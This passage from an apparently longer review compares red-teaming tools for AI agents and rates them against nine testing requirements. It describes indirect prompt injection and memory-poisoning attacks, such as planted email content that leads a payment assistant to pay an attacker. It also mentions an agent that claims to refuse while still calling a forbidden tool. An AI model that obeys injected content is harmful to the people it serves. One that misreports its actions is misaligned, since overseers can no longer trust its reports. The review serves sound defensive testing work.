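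The complaint about tool calls was too broad even in June. One PyRIT connector, for OpenAI's Responses interface, could already run tool calls using Python functions that the tester supplied. But PyRIT then acts as the harness, so the tester learns about the model rather than the deployed agent. *FEAT* (ValbuenaVC, 2026), a proposed change to PyRIT's code, called PyRIT's handling of tools "fragmented". Another connector recognized tool calls but never ran them, and PyRIT had no way to represent an MCP server.

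The connector that did run tools executed only the last call in each turn. If one turn had contained a payment to the attacker followed by a harmless call, PyRIT would have skipped the payment, so a successful attack could have looked like a failure. ValbuenaVC's proposal would run all the calls, add support for MCP, and let a tester record attempted calls without running them. It was still open in early June, and the release page for version 1.2.1 doesn't mention MCP.

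The alliance also describes PyRIT as testing a single target at a time. That is a fair description of how it handles groups of cooperating agents, but according to Microsoft's architecture guide from May 2026, one attack can use many targets, and a target can be a storage account instead of a model. Microsoft's *pyrit executor workflow* documentation describes an indirect attack in which PyRIT uses one target to plant the hostile content, triggers the agent that will read it, and scores the agent's response. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* demonstrates the method on a recruiting app that looks up documents.

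PyRIT still lacks a way to save the agent's state. Its memory component stores PyRIT's own prompts, replies and scores, but not the agent's saved notes or the contents of its mailbox. The study credits PyRIT with exact reproduction because it can replay a stored conversation, but the replay starts from whatever state the agent's services are in at the time. Rubinlake adds that version 1.0 changed the format of stored results, so testers must convert old records before comparing them with new ones.

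The alliance found no official library of attack patterns. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, had already listed more than 53 sets of adversarial prompts and six attack strategies in April. Both can be true if the alliance wanted attacks sorted by its 12 threat categories, since having many prompts doesn't show which threats they cover.

### RAMPART, Promptfoo and Strands Evals

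Microsoft has addressed part of the problem with RAMPART, a separate test framework built on PyRIT and announced in May 2026 in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*. PyRIT is mainly for security researchers examining a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers who want to run safety tests every time they change an agent.

To use RAMPART, an engineer writes an adapter that passes requests to the agent and reports what the agent did. Microsoft's *Overview* of RAMPART lists built-in checks for whether the agent called a certain tool and whether a side effect occurred. The same check can be used in an attack, which the agent fails if it pays a stranger, or in a "probe", which it passes if it pays the right supplier. RAMPART so far includes only one kind of attack, indirect prompt injection.

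RAMPART can check only what its adapter reports, so if the adapter doesn't report tool calls, a check for a forbidden call will never find one. Microsoft's *Quickstart* warns that an empty list means only that nothing was observed. RAMPART therefore labels each result with what the adapter could observe: only the reply, the reply and tool calls, or side effects as well. These labels are a useful part of a coverage report, and other tools could easily copy them.

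The example in RAMPART's quickstart runs a test three times and requires 80% of the runs to be safe, which means all three must be. An agent that obeys the attacker 30% of the time would still pass about one time in three. With more runs, an assistant that pays a thief in one run out of five would meet the 80% threshold. Engineers can change both numbers, and they should raise them when testing irreversible actions.

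Promptfoo, another open-source tool, collects evidence from inside the agent. Many agents can emit traces, which are timed records of their model calls, tool calls and errors. According to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents*, its grader can use a trace to check whether an agent called a forbidden tool, even if the agent claimed to refuse. The attacker can also use a summary of the trace to plan its next attempt. In the guide's example, all the attacks seemed to fail in the same way, but the traces showed that some had passed a content filter before a permission check stopped them.

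The guide gives no success rates for this example, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with SIRAJ, attackers did better when they could see what the agent had done. Promptfoo shares traces with the attacker by default once a tester turns on tracing for red teaming. A tester simulating a stranger who can only send email should turn off this sharing.

Tracing also conflicts with testing an unmodified agent. If an agent doesn't already record its tool calls in enough detail, someone has to add code to it. A trace shows, for example, that the agent called a payment tool, but not necessarily that the bank moved the money.

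Promptfoo's memory-poisoning test goes further than the alliance's. It gives the agent facts to remember, then sends a message meant to corrupt them, followed by a question that depends on the original facts. But the attacker is the user, so the test doesn't cover a false memory that arrives by email. The guide also lists tests for poisoned documents, leaks between users' sessions, and hostile text in code repositories.

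Strands Evals tests agents built with the Strands Agents toolkit. According to Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the tool builds a fresh agent for testing, runs every combination of attack case and strategy, and has a model judge the whole conversation and the tool calls. Its report groups results by strategy and by seven risk categories, such as data exfiltration and breaches of business rules. A separate part of Strands Evals measures how well the agent serves cooperative users.

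The documented attacks come through the conversation, so a tester would have to write extra code to plant an email or alter a tool description. Starting with a fresh agent also doesn't reset the environment. Strands Agents sensibly advises testers to attack the real agent with its tools, but if those tools connect to a live payment service, a successful attack could issue a real refund. The tester has to replace the service with a copy first.

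### Comparison tables by the tools' own authors

Researchers who build a red-teaming platform usually compare it with earlier ones, and theirs usually does better. These comparisons can still be accurate, but the researchers choose what to compare.

In the comparison by Chen, Liu and colleagues, only DTap has every feature. One column requires at least 50 realistic environments, and another requires at least 1,000 realistic tools. DTap has just over 50 environments, while a platform with 45 would get no credit in the environments column. The table also leaves out DoomArena, which had been available for a year and can attack several existing environments.

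AgentDojo's tools change a stored environment, which its coded checks then inspect. This makes it hard to accept the claims by Chen, Liu and colleagues in the DTap paper that AgentDojo is static and that an attacker could game its judges. A better argument for DTap is that its environments are much richer and its tasks involve more tool calls.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compare OpenART only with DTap. One row of their table lists "2 deployed agents" for DTap and 15 agents on five models for OpenART, but the DTap paper reports experiments on four agent frameworks: OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Perhaps they counted only Claude Code and OpenClaw because the other two are kits for building agents, not finished products. If so, the table should explain that. The DTap paper's own counts are also inconsistent, with six combinations of framework and model mentioned in one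 place but results listed for eight.

Other rows in the OpenART comparison count different things for each tool. One sets DTap's 50 services against OpenART's 500,000 "capabilities", although a single service can offer dozens of tools. Another lists four attack surfaces for DTap and eight for OpenART, but OpenART counts tools and MCP servers separately, while DTap delivers its tools through MCP. OpenART does cover some attack surfaces that DTap doesn't, such as long-term memory. The table has no row for the variety of harms, where DTap is far ahead, or for restoring a saved state.

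A fairer comparison would start from requirements that none of the authors chose.

### Eight tools against the nine requirements

The ratings below are based on official documentation for the first four tools and research papers for the others. "Met" means the tool covers every part of the requirement. "Not met" means a published source describes the feature as missing, and "undocumented" means the documentation doesn't describe the feature.

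| Requirement | PyRIT 1.2.1 | RAMPART (June 2026) | Promptfoo (April 2026) | Strands Evals (October 2026) | AgentDojo (2024) | DoomArena (2025) | DTap (May 2026) | OpenART (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target access | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Surface control | Partly | Partly | Partly | Undocumented | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
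| State and reset | Not met | Undocumented | Undocumented | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Adaptive attack | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Met |
| Outcome check | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Met | Met |
| Utility measure | Undocumented | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Containment | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
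| Replayable record | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Coverage report | Undocumented | Partly | Undocumented | Partly | Undocumented | Undocumented | Partly | Partly |

PyRIT's two "not met" ratings are based on the alliance's study, which predates version 1.0. Testers can write a custom PyRIT scorer that queries a ledger, but almost any programmable tool allows this.

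These ratings are strict, and some are close calls. OpenART, for example, tests 15 unmodified agents, more than any other platform in the table. It still gets "partly" for target access because each agent needs its own adapter, which rules out some closed products.

The table doesn't rate five other tools, and a missing column isn't a failing grade:

- Garak is NVIDIA's open-source vulnerability scanner. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, points it at a language model to look for jailbreaks, which is a test of the model and not of an agent's actions.
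- AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent, scans the software around a model, including MCP servers, for security weaknesses.
- Inspect, from the UK's AISI, is a general framework for running and scoring evaluations. How well it meets the requirements depends mostly on what the tester builds with it.
- Petri, from Anthropic, uses one model to probe another in simulated situations. Chen, Liu and colleagues call its environments interactive but highly simplified, though they are describing a competitor.
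- SIRAJ generates attacks and needs a platform to run them on.

### Why different kinds of tool miss different things

Which requirements a tool misses depends mostly on who supplies the environment. PyRIT, RAMPART and Promptfoo connect to an agent the tester already has, so they are quick to adopt and work with almost any agent that accepts a message. But the tester also supplies the systems the agent uses, such as a mailbox or a bank, so these tools can't restore those systems or guarantee that they are simulated. The tools also rely on the agent, or on code the tester adds, for evidence of what happened.

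By contrast, research platforms such as AgentDojo and DTap supply their own mailbox and ledger, so they can inspect and reset both, but the agent has to fit the platform. For instance, a company whose assistant uses an unusual accounting system won't find a copy of it in DTap.

Evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Strands Evals are designed primarily to test whether an agent does its job, so they are well suited to measuring ordinary performance alongside attack success. PyRIT's documentation barely covers measuring the two together. The evaluation frameworks give less help with planting hostile content only in the intended place.

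No tool in the table fully meets the requirement for a replayable record. DTap comes closest, because a configuration file stores the task, the agent's setup and the sequence of planted content, and scripts restore the data. But its paper identifies models by names such as Sonnet-4.5, which don't specify an exact version. The other tools log conversations or tool calls in varying detail, enough to investigate a failure but often not to recreate it.

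Coverage reporting is weak in all of these tools, and none automatically lists what it left out. Strands Evals and DTap break results down by risk category, RAMPART reports what it could observe, and OpenART publishes a list of the surfaces each adapter can reach. A tester could combine these into a decent report.

### Documented features and demonstrated ones

A documented feature may work badly. The evidence behind the ratings varies widely and is strongest for AgentDojo. Its designers published experiments with it, and CAISI, Nasr and colleagues, and the MemoryDojo team have since used it for their own purposes. Those teams would probably have noticed if its environments or checks had failed badly.

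Setia and colleagues have also given DTap some outside scrutiny, and their own judge detected a few harms that DTap's coded checks had missed. "Met" for the outcome check therefore means that DTap judges by the environment, though it can still miss harms. The evidence for OpenART and DoomArena comes mainly from experiments by their own developers.

The public evidence for RAMPART, Promptfoo and Strands Evals is mostly instructions and examples. RAMPART's quickstart prints a summary of three safe runs, but only to show the format. Strands Agents warns that a clean run doesn't prove safety, because a model judges the results and the set of attacks is finite. That is good advice for users of all these tools, but it isn't evidence that Strands Evals finds more flaws than the others.

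An independent evaluator could fill the gap with a fairly simple experiment, running the seeded-flaw test on all the tools with the same agent, budget and setup time. Setup time matters because PyRIT and RAMPART can do much more when an expert writes good adapters and scorers for them. A comparison that used only the default settings would understate what these two tools can do, but allowing unlimited expert help would hide the work they require.

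### Which tools could work together

In principle, tools that supply attacks work well with platforms that supply environments. For the payment assistant, a tester could connect the agent to DTap's copies of Gmail and PayPal, then use PyRIT to write the attacks. PyRIT's workflow for indirect attacks takes separate components for planting content, triggering the agent and scoring. The tester would write three pieces of code: one that passes PyRIT's text to DTap's injection server, one that gives the assistant the owner's request, and one that checks the simulated PayPal account for a payment to the attacker.

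SIRAJ's small trained attacker could replace PyRIT, as long as the tester stopped the attacker from rewriting the owner's request. OpenART's adapters could add long-term memory and standing instructions. RAMPART or Promptfoo could save a successful attack as a test that runs whenever the company changes the assistant.

Combining tools creates new problems. If PyRIT allows five turns and DTap's attack generator then makes ten more attempts, the attacker's budget is larger than either tool's settings show. Each tool also keeps its own log, so the tester needs a shared identifier to match a prompt in one log with a payment in the other. The alliance mentions BlackIce, a Databricks container that bundles 14 AI security tools, including PyRIT. Bundling saves testers from installing each tool separately, but it doesn't solve these problems, and testers would still have to connect the tools to the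 same environment and judge.

This combination would still need network controls around the whole agent, and someone would have to write the coverage report. A small company may not need all of it. If its assistant has only four tools, an engineer could build a simple fake mailbox and ledger, connect them through a RAMPART adapter, and have the adapter report every change to the ledger. This setup would test far fewer situations than DTap, but it would test the company's own agent and check where the money went.
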